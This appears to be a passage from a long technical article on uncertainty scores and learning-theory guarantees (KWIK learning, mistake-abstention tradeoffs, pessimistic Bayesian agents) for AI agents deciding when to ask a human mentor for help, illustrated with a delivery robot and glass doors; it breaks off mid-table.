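# What formal guarantees about asking for help require of an uncertainty signal

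## Asking for help when a score crosses a threshold

A learning system that can ask for help can either act on its own prediction or hand the case to someone more competent and use their answer. Researchers in robotics and AI safety study such systems mainly because a trained neural network produces an output for every input, even one quite unlike its training data, and it is often impossible to tell from the output alone that it is worthless. To decide when to ask, the system needs a score that tends to be high when its prediction is bad. Such scores are easy to find, and one popular family measures how unusual an input is for the network, but it comes with no formal guarantee. Learning theory has several proofs that an agent with a mentor will rarely err, or will rarely ask, provided its score meets certain conditions. Whether the popular scores meet those conditions has to be established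 separately.

### An agent, a mentor and a threshold

Suppose a delivery robot photographs each doorway in an office building, and a neural network classifies the doorway as passable or blocked. The network learned to do this from thousands of pictures of wooden and steel doors. The robot comes to a closed, frameless glass door, and the network classifies it as passable. The robot is the *agent*. A technician on a radio link is the *mentor*, a human or trusted system that gives the right label or takes over the steering when the agent asks. The *uncertainty signal* is a number $u(x)$ that the robot computes from the photograph $x$, and the *ask rule* turns that number into a decision. The rule is almost always a threshold, where the robot asks if $u(x)$ exceeds $\tau$ and acts otherwise.

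The rule can fail in two ways. If the glass door scores below $\tau$, the robot drives into it without first calling the technician. This is a *silent error*, a wrong prediction or harmful action without a request for help. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar term, "silent failures", and proposes handing control to a human supervisor to prevent them. In a *needless ask*, the robot stops and calls the technician about a wooden door it would have handled correctly.

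Each needless request for help does less harm, but the harm adds up. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that the expert has limited availability and that the robot should not overload them. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark that subtracts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step for each query, so at α = 1 an agent that always defers to the expert earns a net reward of roughly zero.

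Lowering $\tau$ turns silent errors into requests for help but also adds needless requests; raising it does the reverse. The threshold is mostly chosen by trial. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) let a game-playing agent consult a language model whenever its uncertainty passed $\tau$, and searched for the best value between 0.10 and 1.20. With mid-sized language models, the best value was above 0.9. With the largest, it was 0.12 on one size of map, and the agent then consulted the model at nearly every step. The best threshold evidently depended on the quality of the language model as well as on the signal. They say that they use their signal to trigger intervention and do not treat it as calibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a percentile of recent uncertainty values instead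 of a fixed threshold, on the grounds that nobody knows the size of those values in advance.

Setting thresholds at percentiles gives some control over how often an agent asks for help, but not over when it asks. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) worked with an agent that had learned to collect a coin at the far right of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, as it always had. With thresholds set at percentiles of its own confidence during training, the agent asked for help very nearly as often as intended, but mostly at the wall, after it had missed the coin. Using a novelty score on the agent's internal features spread the requests more evenly and worked about as well as asking at random with a fixed probability.

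### Building a feature-density score

The novelty scores here come from inside the agent's network. In an image classifier, many layers turn a photograph $x$ into a feature vector $z$, a list of often several hundred numbers, and a last layer turns $z$ into a class. The network without its last layer is the *feature map* $f$, so $z = f(x)$. Photographs that the network treats alike tend to have feature vectors that are close together, and one can measure how densely the training data populate any region of the feature space.

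Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, do this in the plainest way available. After training, they pass every training input through the feature map once and sort the resulting vectors by class. For each class $c$, with $n_c$ of the $n$ training inputs, they compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the vectors, their covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ (how far they spread, and in which directions) and the share $\pi_c = n_c/n$. Each class thereby gets one Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around its mean, and the density of the whole is the weighted sum

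$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c \, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c).$$

The *feature-density score* of a new input is its negative log density,

$$u(x) = -\log q(f(x)),$$

which is high where training features are sparse. The fit needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, only one more pass through the training set.

Suppose the robot's feature map has a single output, with passable doorways centred on 0 and blocked ones on 6, and that both classes have variance 1 and are equally common. A doorway with feature 0 then scores 1.6, one at 3, halfway between the classes, scores 5.4, and one at 12 scores 19.6. A glass door at 12 would stand out, but a glass door at 0 would score 1.6, the same as an ordinary open doorway, and no threshold could separate them.

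This recipe goes by the name DDU, after the paper's title, and it has relatives. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, introduced DUQ, which dispenses with densities and measures the distance to a class centre. Each class has a centre $e_c$ and a learned weight matrix $W_c$, and the network computes

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{m}\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

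where $m$ is the length of the centre vector and $\sigma$ a length scale chosen by the user. $K_c$ is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 away from it. The class with the largest value is the prediction; if even that value is small, the input is far from everything and counts as uncertain. Between the two methods lies the Mahalanobis distance of *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), the squared distance to the nearest class mean after rescaling by a covariance matrix that all classes share:

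$$\min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c).$$

If the classes have equal shares and the same covariance, and only the nearest class is counted, the negative log density reduces to this, up to a constant and a factor of one half. Both DUQ and DDU also constrain the training of the feature map so that different inputs are less likely to have the same features. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still presents both as standard methods for a single network, with a warning that their reliability depends on architecture and training choices.

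### How researchers test these scores

The usual test of an uncertainty score measures how well it separates familiar inputs from novel ones, using a dataset of each. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network on FashionMNIST, small pictures of clothing, and then scored unseen clothing together with MNIST, pictures of handwritten digits. A good score is low on the clothes and high on the digits. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of novel inputs above the threshold against the share of familiar inputs above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under the curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly drawn novel input scores higher than a randomly drawn familiar one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their method, DUQ, reached 0.955 on clothes against digits. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution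 detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reviewed the field's metrics and found no paper that omitted AUROC.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks unfamiliar cases above familiar ones, but an agent that uses the score to decide when to ask for help also needs a suitable threshold. Suppose the robot scores 100 familiar doorways and 100 unfamiliar ones. Of the familiar doorways, 95 score 10 and five, in bad light, score 30. The unfamiliar doorways all score 20. An unfamiliar doorway scores higher than a familiar one in 95% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95. If the robot asks for help when the score exceeds $\tau = 15$, it asks about every unfamiliar doorway and five familiar ones. With $\tau = 25$, it asks about the same five familiar doorways and none of the unfamiliar ones, although the AUROC is still 0.95.

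Knowing a good threshold for one network doesn't help set one for another. Doubling every feature and halving the last layer's weights leaves a network's predictions unchanged, but with 512 features it raises every feature-density score by 512 × log 2, or about 355. The AUROC stays the same because every score shifts by the same amount.

The AUROC doesn't determine the error rate either. At $\tau = 15$ the robot acts on the 95 familiar doorways that score 10. If it misjudges one of them, about 1 per cent of its unaided decisions are silent errors; if it misjudges 30, about 32 per cent are. The AUROC is 0.95 in both cases, because its calculation uses the labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar", not whether the robot's verdicts were right. The number of asks depends on the share of doorways that are unfamiliar. If one doorway in a hundred is unfamiliar, $\tau = 15$ gives about 60 asks per thousand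 doorways, some 50 of them about familiar doorways. If half are unfamiliar, it gives 525.

With real detectors, the miss rate at a fixed threshold depends on the kind of novel input. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a detector called ODIN on a network that classifies images into the ten everyday categories of CIFAR-10. They set the threshold so that 5 per cent of familiar images triggered the detector. At that threshold it missed 4.3 per cent of the novel images in the first test set, 11.4 per cent in the second and 50.9 per cent in the third, which contained photographs of house numbers. Another detector, SNGP, missed only 5 per cent of the house numbers under the same rule but did worst on the first set, where ODIN had done best. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the ranking of detectors also changed across seventeen test domains. The Mahalanobis distance had the best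 average but failed badly on ImageNet.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a feature-based score measures whether features lie far from training features, which can differ from whether the input comes from a different source. An agent deciding whether to ask a mentor needs to predict its own errors, which is different from both. A door painted bright purple is novel but opens like any other, so the agent doesn't need to ask about it. It may misjudge a familiar steel door photographed through steam and not ask. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) observes that evaluations mostly treat detecting novelty and predicting wrong answers separately. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested them together by mixing the clothes and the digits, discarding the most uncertain share, and computing accuracy on the rest, with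 every digit counted as an error. This is closer to deployment than the AUROC, as they say, but the result still depends on how many digits are in the mix.

### Five properties that proofs use

Proofs about asking for help rest on properties of other kinds. Five of them recur, and the frameworks differ in which they demand.

*Soundness* requires that, for every input $x$, if $u(x)$ is below $\tau$, the agent's error on $x$ is below a stated bound. For the robot, this requires that every doorway scoring under 15 get the right verdict. One shut glass door with a score of 12 and the verdict "passable" would violate soundness, even if the robot had judged the previous ten thousand doorways correctly.

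An *ask budget* is a proved limit on either the total number of requests for help or their long-run rate. If the building has 40 doorways that never change, and the robot remembers each answer, it asks at most 40 times. It is difficult to have both soundness and an ask budget, though each is trivial alone. A signal that is always above the threshold is sound because the robot never acts unaided, and one that is always below it gives a budget of zero because the robot never asks.

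The usual connection between them is *shrinking with data*, meaning that the signal at an input falls as relevant answers accumulate. After the technician has explained a few glass doors, the score at the next one should drop below $\tau$, or the robot will keep calling forever. Mukhoti and colleagues include this property in their definition of epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of data), which is high at an unseen input and decreases once that input is added to the training set and the model is updated.

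*Calibration* is agreement between stated error probabilities and observed error frequencies, on average over a distribution of inputs. Among doorways where the robot estimates its chance of error at 10 per cent, it should err at about one in ten. A feature-density score of 19.6 is not a probability, so calibration does not apply to it until a further step converts it into one.

*Coverage* is a proven lower bound on how often a decision is right, or a set of candidate answers contains a right one, averaged over inputs like those used to set the threshold. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), the user of a language-instructed robot picks a task completion rate, and the method sets the robot's threshold for asking to reach that rate, provided the human helps faithfully. Because the guarantee is an average, the errors can all fall on one kind of input. If 20 of every 1,000 doorways are glass,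 the robot can misjudge every glass one and still be right 98 per cent of the time.

### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee is a conditional statement. It has assumptions, a quantity that it bounds, and a probability with which the bound holds. A small case from Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, shows all of these at once. They use a biased coin; an automatic door that opens on approach with some unknown probability $p$ will do as well. The robot has to state $p$ to within $\varepsilon$. Until it can, it asks, and each ask shows it one more trial of the door. Assume that the trials are independent and that $p$ stays fixed. Then after

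$$T \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

asks, the observed share of openings lies within $\varepsilon$ of $p$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, 185 asks are enough. For an accuracy of 0.05 the number is 738. If someone repairs the door halfway through, the theorem is as true as before and has no bearing on the robot.

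Two guarantees can state the same percentage even though one applies to whole runs and the other to individual decisions. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* argues that ordinary learning bounds are too weak when test inputs may not resemble the training data and one mistaken prediction can be a catastrophe. In the framework of Li, Littman and Walsh, an adversary may choose the inputs, and a single answer outside the tolerance makes the whole run a failure. A $\delta$ of 5 per cent therefore means that, on average, at least 95 runs in 100 contain no bad answer. A 95 per cent coverage guarantee, by contrast, allows an average of 50 wrong decisions in every thousand.

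## Knows-what-it-knows learning and its limit on questions

The automatic door that takes 185 questions to learn is the smallest case of a framework that Li and colleagues call "knows what it knows", or KWIK. The framework's proofs are short enough to show where each one uses the uncertainty signal.

### The protocol

A KWIK problem starts with a *hypothesis class* $H$, the set of functions that the learner considers possible, together with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. An adversary picks the true function $h^*$ from $H$ and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input $x$, the learner either gives an answer $\hat y$ or replies "I don't know", which amounts to asking the mentor. After an ask, and only then, it sees the true value $h^*(x)$, possibly with noise. The learner has to meet two conditions:

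- With probability at least $1-\delta$, every answer it gives in the whole run satisfies $|\hat y - h^*(x)| \le \varepsilon$.
- It asks at most $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$ times, where $B$ is ideally a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the parameters that describe $H$.

The first condition is soundness, up to the failure probability, and the second is an ask budget.

KWIK lets an adversary choose the inputs because a learner's behaviour affects what it sees next. A robot that turns back from every doorway it believes blocked will meet different doorways from one that tries them all. The older PAC ("probably approximately correct") model trains the learner on a batch of labelled inputs from a fixed distribution and tests it on new inputs from the same distribution, so its guarantees no longer hold once the robot's choices change which inputs it meets. KWIK keeps PAC's accuracy requirement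 but does not assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution.

### Hypotheses that still disagree

If $H$ is finite and the mentor's answers are noise-free, Li and colleagues' *enumeration algorithm* meets both conditions. The learner keeps a list of all hypotheses that fit the answers so far. For each input, it computes every remaining hypothesis's prediction. If the predictions all match, it outputs that value; otherwise, it asks the mentor and removes every hypothesis whose prediction was wrong.

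The uncertainty signal is the number of different predictions among the surviving hypotheses, and the learner asks when that number exceeds the threshold of one. Soundness holds because $h^*$ is never removed from the list, so a unanimous prediction is also the prediction of $h^*$. The learner asks only when at least two surviving hypotheses disagree, which means at least one is wrong. Each answer therefore removes at least one hypothesis, and because $h^*$ always remains, the learner asks at most $|H|-1$ times.

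Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorised the outcome for each group might have to ask about all of them. But there are only 90 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 89 questions. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the fights have no other cause.

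Noise means the learner has to ask more often, because one noisy answer can't rule anything out. The learner for the automatic door has to average over many trials. A building with 40 automatic doors, each with its own probability, needs 40 such learners, and nothing the robot learns about one door helps it with the others. Each learner may use only a fortieth of the overall failure probability. For the same tolerance of 0.1 and an overall failure probability of 5 per cent, that comes to 369 asks per door instead of 185, or 14,760 altogether.

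Disagreement still works as a signal when answers are noisy, but the robot has to ask many more questions. Suppose the robot has two predictors for the probability that a door opens, and at least one of them is always accurate to within $\varepsilon/4$. If their predictions differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, their average is off by at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/4$, and the robot can use it. If they differ by more, it asks, and adds up each predictor's squared errors over these asks. Li and colleagues show that after $\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{3}{\delta}$ such disagreements, the predictor with the smaller total is, with high probability, the accurate one. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is 3,276 asks, whereas without noise one would be enough. Disagreement among several networks is a popular uncertainty signal in practice, but this proof applies only if one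 of the networks is right, because two networks that both mistake glass doors for open ones will agree and the robot won't ask.

### Known directions in linear regression

A learner can predict outputs for inputs it hasn't asked about only if its hypotheses relate the outputs of different inputs. The simplest such hypotheses are linear functions, $f(x) = x^\top\theta^*$, where the weight vector $\theta^*$ is unknown. In Li and colleagues' example, an agent repeatedly drives through a small road network by one of three routes. Each stretch of road has a known vector of three features, and its cost is the dot product of that vector with the weights $(1, 2, 0)$, which the agent doesn't know.

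On its first trip the agent takes the middle route and finds that a stretch with features $(1,1,1)$ costs 3 and one with $(1,0,0)$ costs 1. It can now work out that a stretch with features $(0,1,1)$ costs 2, although it has never been on one, because that vector is the difference of the two it has seen. It can't work out the cost of $(0,0,1)$, which is not a linear combination of the two. An agent that fitted weights to its data in the ordinary way might settle on $(1,1,1)$, which fits both observations exactly. Under those weights, the middle route would cost 13 and the others 14, so the agent would keep taking the middle route and never discover that the top one costs 12.

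An input counts as known here if it lies in the span of earlier inputs, even if it isn't close to any of them. A novelty score based on distance would have flagged $(0,1,1)$ needlessly.

With noisy answers, "spans" has to become a matter of degree. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, found a single number that does this. Let $x$ have $n$ components and length at most 1, let $\theta^*$ have length at most $M$, and let the noise $\eta$ in each answer have mean zero and size at most $S$. Stack the inputs with known answers as the rows of a matrix $D$, the noisy answers in a vector $z$, and define

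$$Q = (I + D^\top D)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\theta = Q D^\top z .$$

The learner predicts $\hat y = x^\top\hat\theta$ if $\lVert Qx\rVert < \alpha_0$ and asks otherwise. The identity matrix $I$ is a regularization term that pulls the estimate towards zero in directions with no data and ensures that the inverse exists.

Why does a small $\lVert Qx\rVert$ make the prediction accurate? The answers are $z = D\theta^* + \eta$, and $D^\top D$ equals $Q^{-1} - I$. Substituting both gives the error

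$$\hat y - y = \underbrace{x^\top Q D^\top \eta}_{\text{noise}} \; - \; \underbrace{x^\top Q\,\theta^*}_{\text{regularization}} .$$

The regularization error is at most $\lVert Qx\rVert\, M$, so it stays below $\varepsilon/2$ if $\alpha_0 \le \varepsilon/2M$. The noise error is a weighted sum of the individual noises, in which the answer at $x_i$ has the weight $x^\top Q x_i$. The squares of these weights add up to

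$$x^\top Q\, D^\top D\, Q x \;\le\; x^\top Q x \;\le\; \lVert Qx\rVert ,$$

and many small weights let the noises cancel. Azuma's inequality, a standard bound for such sums, puts the probability that the noise error exceeds $\varepsilon/2$ at no more than $2\exp(-\varepsilon^2/16S^2\alpha_0)$. A small enough threshold therefore controls both errors.

The ask budget comes from the trace of $Q$, the sum of its diagonal entries. Before any data, $Q = I$ and the trace is $n$. When an answer at $x$ arrives, $Q$ becomes

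$$Q - \frac{(Qx)(Qx)^\top}{1 + x^\top Q x},$$

and the trace falls by $\lVert Qx\rVert^2/(1 + x^\top Qx)$. The denominator is at most 2, and the learner asks only when $\lVert Qx\rVert \ge \alpha_0$, so each ask lowers the trace by at least $\alpha_0^2/2$. Since the trace can never reach zero, there are fewer than

$$\frac{2n}{\alpha_0^2}$$

asks, whatever inputs the adversary picks. This is shrinking with data in a precise form: the learner starts with a fixed stock of uncertainty, and every question uses up a minimum amount of it.

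Suppose the inputs are two-dimensional and a robot starts with 99 answers at $(1,0)$ from its factory training and none elsewhere. Then $Q$ has diagonal entries 0.01 and 1, so the signal is 0.01 at $(1,0)$ and 1 at $(0,1)$. With $\alpha_0 = 0.05$, the robot answers by itself at $(1,0)$ and asks at $(0,1)$. It also answers at $(0.999, 0.04)$, where the signal is 0.041, because that input has only a small component in the unexplored direction. If the robot had started with no data, its signal at $(1,0)$ would have been $1/(1+k)$ after $k$ answers there, and it would have stopped asking after 20. It would have needed another 20 answers along the other axis. The general bound allows 1,600 questions because it has to cover inputs that arrive in the worst possible order.

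A threshold of $\alpha_0 = 0.05$ suits $M = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and nearly noise-free answers. If the noise can be as large as 0.5, and the noise error at a given input may exceed its limit once in 10,000 times, $\alpha_0$ must fall to about 0.00025. One axis then takes about 4,000 questions, and the general bound is above 60 million.

The bound must hold over the whole run, because one bad answer makes the run a failure and the run has no fixed length. Walsh and colleagues sort the inputs into bands by the size of their signal, assign smaller failure probabilities to the lower bands, and use the trace argument to count how many inputs can fall into each. That count works if $Q$ changes after every input, which requires a true answer even when the learner did not ask. If the learner gets true answers only when it asks, as in Li and colleagues' protocol, the noise bound has to hold for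 all directions at once. The usual inequality for this shrinks the permitted $\alpha_0$ by roughly a factor of $n$ and multiplies the bound on asks by $n^2$. The difference hardly matters in two dimensions, but it does matter for the several hundred features of a neural network.

An earlier KWIK learner for the same problem, by Strehl and Littman, kept two measures of certainty. One reflected how many past samples there were and how close they lay to the current input, and the other reflected whether those samples were suitable for a least-squares estimate. The learner asked when either was low. The single number $\lVert Qx\rVert$ can replace both measures because it is high both when there are too few samples and when the samples are the wrong ones. It is high at $(1,0)$ for a robot with only three answers there, and at $(0,1)$ for a robot whose 99 answers are all at $(1,0)$.

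Walsh and colleagues intended their learner for exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. When the learner outputs "I don't know", the agent assumes that the unknown option gives the highest possible reward and tries it, rather than asking anyone for help. With a KWIK learner as its model of the world, such an agent takes only a polynomial number of suboptimal steps, with high probability. In a simulated stock market with three sectors of two stocks each, the new learner found a good policy sooner than Strehl and Littman's, while linear regression with occasional random actions never found the correct model. Walsh and colleagues set $\alpha_0$ to 1.0 for this experiment. The theorem requires $\alpha_0 \le \varepsilon/2M$, so at this setting it can't guarantee a tolerance smaller than $2M$, twice the largest length that the weight vector can have. The signal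 was useful well outside the range in which the proof applies, so the proof doesn't explain this result.

### The price of never being wrong

In the *mistake-bound* model, a learner must always answer and receives a correction after each mistake. Any KWIK learner can become a mistake-bound learner with the same bound by guessing whenever it would have asked, but converting a mistake-bound learner to a KWIK learner can make the bound far larger.

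Suppose a doorway has $n$ yes-or-no properties, such as whether the door is ajar or the floor is dry, and is passable exactly when an unknown set of conditions all hold. Such a rule is called a conjunction. A mistake-bound learner can guess "blocked" whenever it is unsure. Each wrong guess reveals a passable doorway, so the learner can drop every condition that doorway failed to meet. After at most $n+1$ mistakes it knows the rule. A KWIK learner isn't allowed to guess when it is unsure. It has to collect blocked doorways until they determine the rule, and Li and colleagues state that this may take $\Omega(2^{n/2})$ questions, meaning at least a constant times $2^{n/2}$. With 40 properties, the mistake-bound learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need on the order of a million questions.

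*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, uses an even simpler class called *singletons*, in which exactly one combination of properties gets the answer "yes". A learner that answers "no" until it is wrong makes one mistake and then knows the answer for every combination. A KWIK learner must ask about each combination it hasn't seen, since any of them might be the one that gets "yes". With 20 properties, it may have to ask 1,048,575 questions, nearly all of them about combinations where "no" was right.

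Simple thresholds behave the same way. Suppose a robot can push open any door up to some unknown weight limit, and there are 1,024 possible limits. If the adversary presents doors from lightest to heaviest, each successful push rules out one limit, and the robot asks up to 1,023 times. If it instead guessed with the majority of the remaining limits, it would make at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake would rule out at least half of them. A KWIK learner has to ask even when it may learn almost nothing, because an answer is unsafe if even one remaining hypothesis predicts a different outcome.

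### Buying fewer questions with a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues therefore allow the learner $k$ mistakes. Their signal is the size of the minority among the surviving hypotheses. With $k = 1$ and 1,024 possible weight limits, the learner asks if the minority numbers at least $\sqrt{1024} = 32$ and otherwise goes with the majority. Before its one mistake, every ask strikes out at least 32 hypotheses, so there can be at most 32 asks. The mistake itself leaves fewer than 32 hypotheses, and enumeration deals with those in at most 30 further asks. The total stays within 64, against 1,023 with no mistakes. In general, $k$ mistakes bring the number of asks down to at most

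$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)},$$

which for the same 1,024 limits gives 20 asks with four mistakes. With ten, majority voting makes asking unnecessary.

In this proof, raising the threshold from one dissenter to 32 avoids more than 900 questions but allows one silent error. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the error is a scratched door, but if the robot or a bystander wouldn't recover from it, only the one-dissenter threshold is useful.

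Counting hypotheses takes too long for large classes, and Sayedi and colleagues give faster algorithms for two of them. One learns a rule of the form "blocked if any of these warning signs is present", with $n$ candidate signs. If a doorway shows exactly one sign whose meaning is unknown, and the other signs don't settle the answer, the learner asks. If it shows two or more, the learner answers "blocked", and if that is wrong, it learns that none of those signs is a warning. With $M$ mistakes it asks at most $n - 2M$ times, so its mistakes and questions together never exceed the $n$ mistakes of the ordinary learner.

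The other algorithm, for linear classifiers, bears more directly on neural networks, whose last layer is one. All weight vectors that fit the answers so far form a region of space, and a new input cuts that region in two according to the class each vector would assign. The learner asks unless one part is a small enough share of the whole; a Bayesian learner would compare probabilities where this one compares volumes. If the two classes are separated by a margin $\gamma$ in $d$ dimensions, a region of a certain minimum size always survives, so the volume can shrink only by a factor of

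$$R = \left(\frac{1+\gamma/\sqrt d}{\gamma/\sqrt d}\right)^{d}$$

over the whole run. This gives $k$ mistakes and $O(R^{1/k}\log R)$ asks. With 512 features and a margin of 0.1, and leaving out the unstated constant, allowing 1,000 mistakes gives a bound of about 45,000 asks. Allowing 100 gives about $3\times10^{15}$. A guarantee of this kind exists for a network's last layer, then, but not with a number of silent errors that anyone would call small.

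Counting hypotheses doesn't work for infinite classes, and Li and colleagues had left open whether a notion of dimension could replace the count. Zhang and Chaudhuri supply one for the relaxed problem in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016). According to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), this dimension bounds the expected number of abstentions for a guaranteed number of mistakes.

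All of these relaxed versions of KWIK need more feedback than a mentor normally gives. In Sayedi and colleagues' model, the learner finds out the true label after every input, even when it didn't ask. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) notes that the relaxed KWIK model requires this in general. A robot gets this feedback if it drives into a glass door, but not if it mistakes an open doorway for a blocked one and turns round. It may then repeat that mistake every day, even though it is permitted only one.

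Work from 2026 weakens the adversary instead. Most doorways a robot meets are ordinary and only some are unlike any before, so this work assumes that most inputs come from a fixed distribution and an adversary injects the others. The learner doesn't know which are which, and abstaining counts against it only on ordinary inputs. Some infinite classes that can't be learned when an adversary chooses every input become learnable in this setting. For instance, if a weight limit can lie anywhere in a continuous range, an adversary who chooses every input can always test the middle of the remaining range and force mistakes without end. The relevant measure of a class is now its *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for such thresholds.

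The results depend heavily on whether the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) reports that, over $T$ rounds, a learner that knows the distribution can make $O(d^2\log T)$ mistakes and an expected $O(d)$ abstentions on ordinary inputs. For an unknown distribution and an adversary that fixes its injections in advance, Yu and Blanchard have a learner that makes $O(T^{3/4})$ mistakes and $O(d^2T^{3/4}(\log T)^{5/3})$ abstentions on ordinary inputs. If $d = 1$ and the hidden constant is one, this abstention bound falls below $T$ only after nearly 500 million rounds, and until then a learner that abstained on every input would satisfy it.

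*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) describes an algorithm that relies on knowing the distribution of normal inputs. The algorithm computes a *shattering probability*, the chance that $k$ inputs drawn from the distribution could still receive every combination of labels from the surviving hypotheses. When it answers, it picks the label that would leave this probability larger, much as Sayedi and colleagues' learner goes with the majority. It could use estimates of the probabilities to within about 5 per cent instead of the distribution itself. Knowing what normal inputs look like can therefore improve a guarantee about asking. But the algorithm uses that knowledge to work out how much the hypotheses could still disagree on normal inputs, which a score for how unusual the present input is doesn't provide.

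### When no hypothesis is right

Every accuracy proof so far has assumed realizability, meaning that the true function is in $H$. Under Li and colleagues' definition, when this assumption fails, the limit on questions must still hold but the answers need not be accurate. This is sensible in exploration, since an agent that never stops investigating is no use. For an agent with a mentor, accuracy should take priority over the limit. Otherwise, when its assumptions fail, the agent still stops asking once it reaches the limit and begins to make errors without alerting the mentor.

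For example, suppose the truth is $y = |x|$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, but the learner of Walsh and colleagues assumes a straight line through zero. It asks 20 times at $x = 1$, gets the answer 1 each time, and estimates a slope of 0.95. The signal at $x = 1$ is now 0.048, just under the threshold of 0.05. It is also 0.048 at $x = -1$, because a line through zero has the same slope on both sides. The learner therefore answers $-0.95$ there without asking, though the correct answer is 1. The signal can't detect this error because $Q$ depends only on where the learner has asked, not on the answers it received.

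Enumeration does slightly better. If an answer contradicts every hypothesis left on the list, the list becomes empty, which shows that something is wrong. But the learner can detect this only by asking, and it stops asking once a single hypothesis remains.

Li and colleagues listed the unrealizable case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, addressed it by letting every function in $H$ differ somewhat from the truth. Efficient learning in their sense still yields efficient reinforcement learning, but it can be substantially slower than ordinary KWIK learning, even for simple problems. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) instead drops the requirement that every answer be accurate. It assigns a penalty to each mistake and each abstention, and bounds the learner's *regret*, the amount by which its total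 penalty exceeds that of the best rule in a given class. KWIK corresponds to an infinite penalty for mistakes, provided the labels arrive in every round. With a finite penalty, the theorem no longer needs the truth to be in the class, but it also permits silent errors, and the learner may handle glass doors badly if every rule in the class does.

Arbital recommends KWIK as a model for reliable prediction in AI alignment, but says it is hard to prove that a class is KWIK-learnable if it is more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a set of linear predictors. Gaussian processes, which fit smooth curves with error bars, extend the linear case to some curved functions. For a trained network, the closest equivalent is to treat the feature vector $f(x)$ as the input and compute $\lVert Qf(x)\rVert$, with the features scaled to have length at most 1. The trace argument still applies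 and limits the number of questions. The accuracy guarantee requires the right answer to be a linear function of the features, even on inputs absent from the network's training data. A glass door with the same features as an open doorway breaks that assumption, because no function of the features can give the two different answers.

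## Bayesian agents that query a mentor

A learner with more hypotheses is more likely to have the right one among them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that can consider every world a computer program could simulate. That list is infinite, so the agent can't count the remaining hypotheses as the enumeration algorithm does. Instead, it assigns each one a probability and is cautious about all those that remain probable enough.

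At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *world-model* gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment may never return to an earlier state, so some mistakes can be permanent. Each world-model $\nu$ starts with a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$, and the weights add up to 1. After each step the agent computes the posterior weights by multiplying each model's weight by the probability the model gave to the observation and reward received, then rescaling the weights so they again add up to 1.

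### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a fixed share $\beta$. This is the top set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$. The *value* of a policy in a world-model, $V_\nu^\pi$, is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each policy, the agent finds the lowest value in any model of the top set, and it follows the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

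$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi .$$

The value this policy has in its worst world is the *pessimistic value* $Y_t$.

Suppose the delivery robot stands before a doorway, with three world-models left and two policies to choose from:

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of driving through | Value of a detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doorway is open | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
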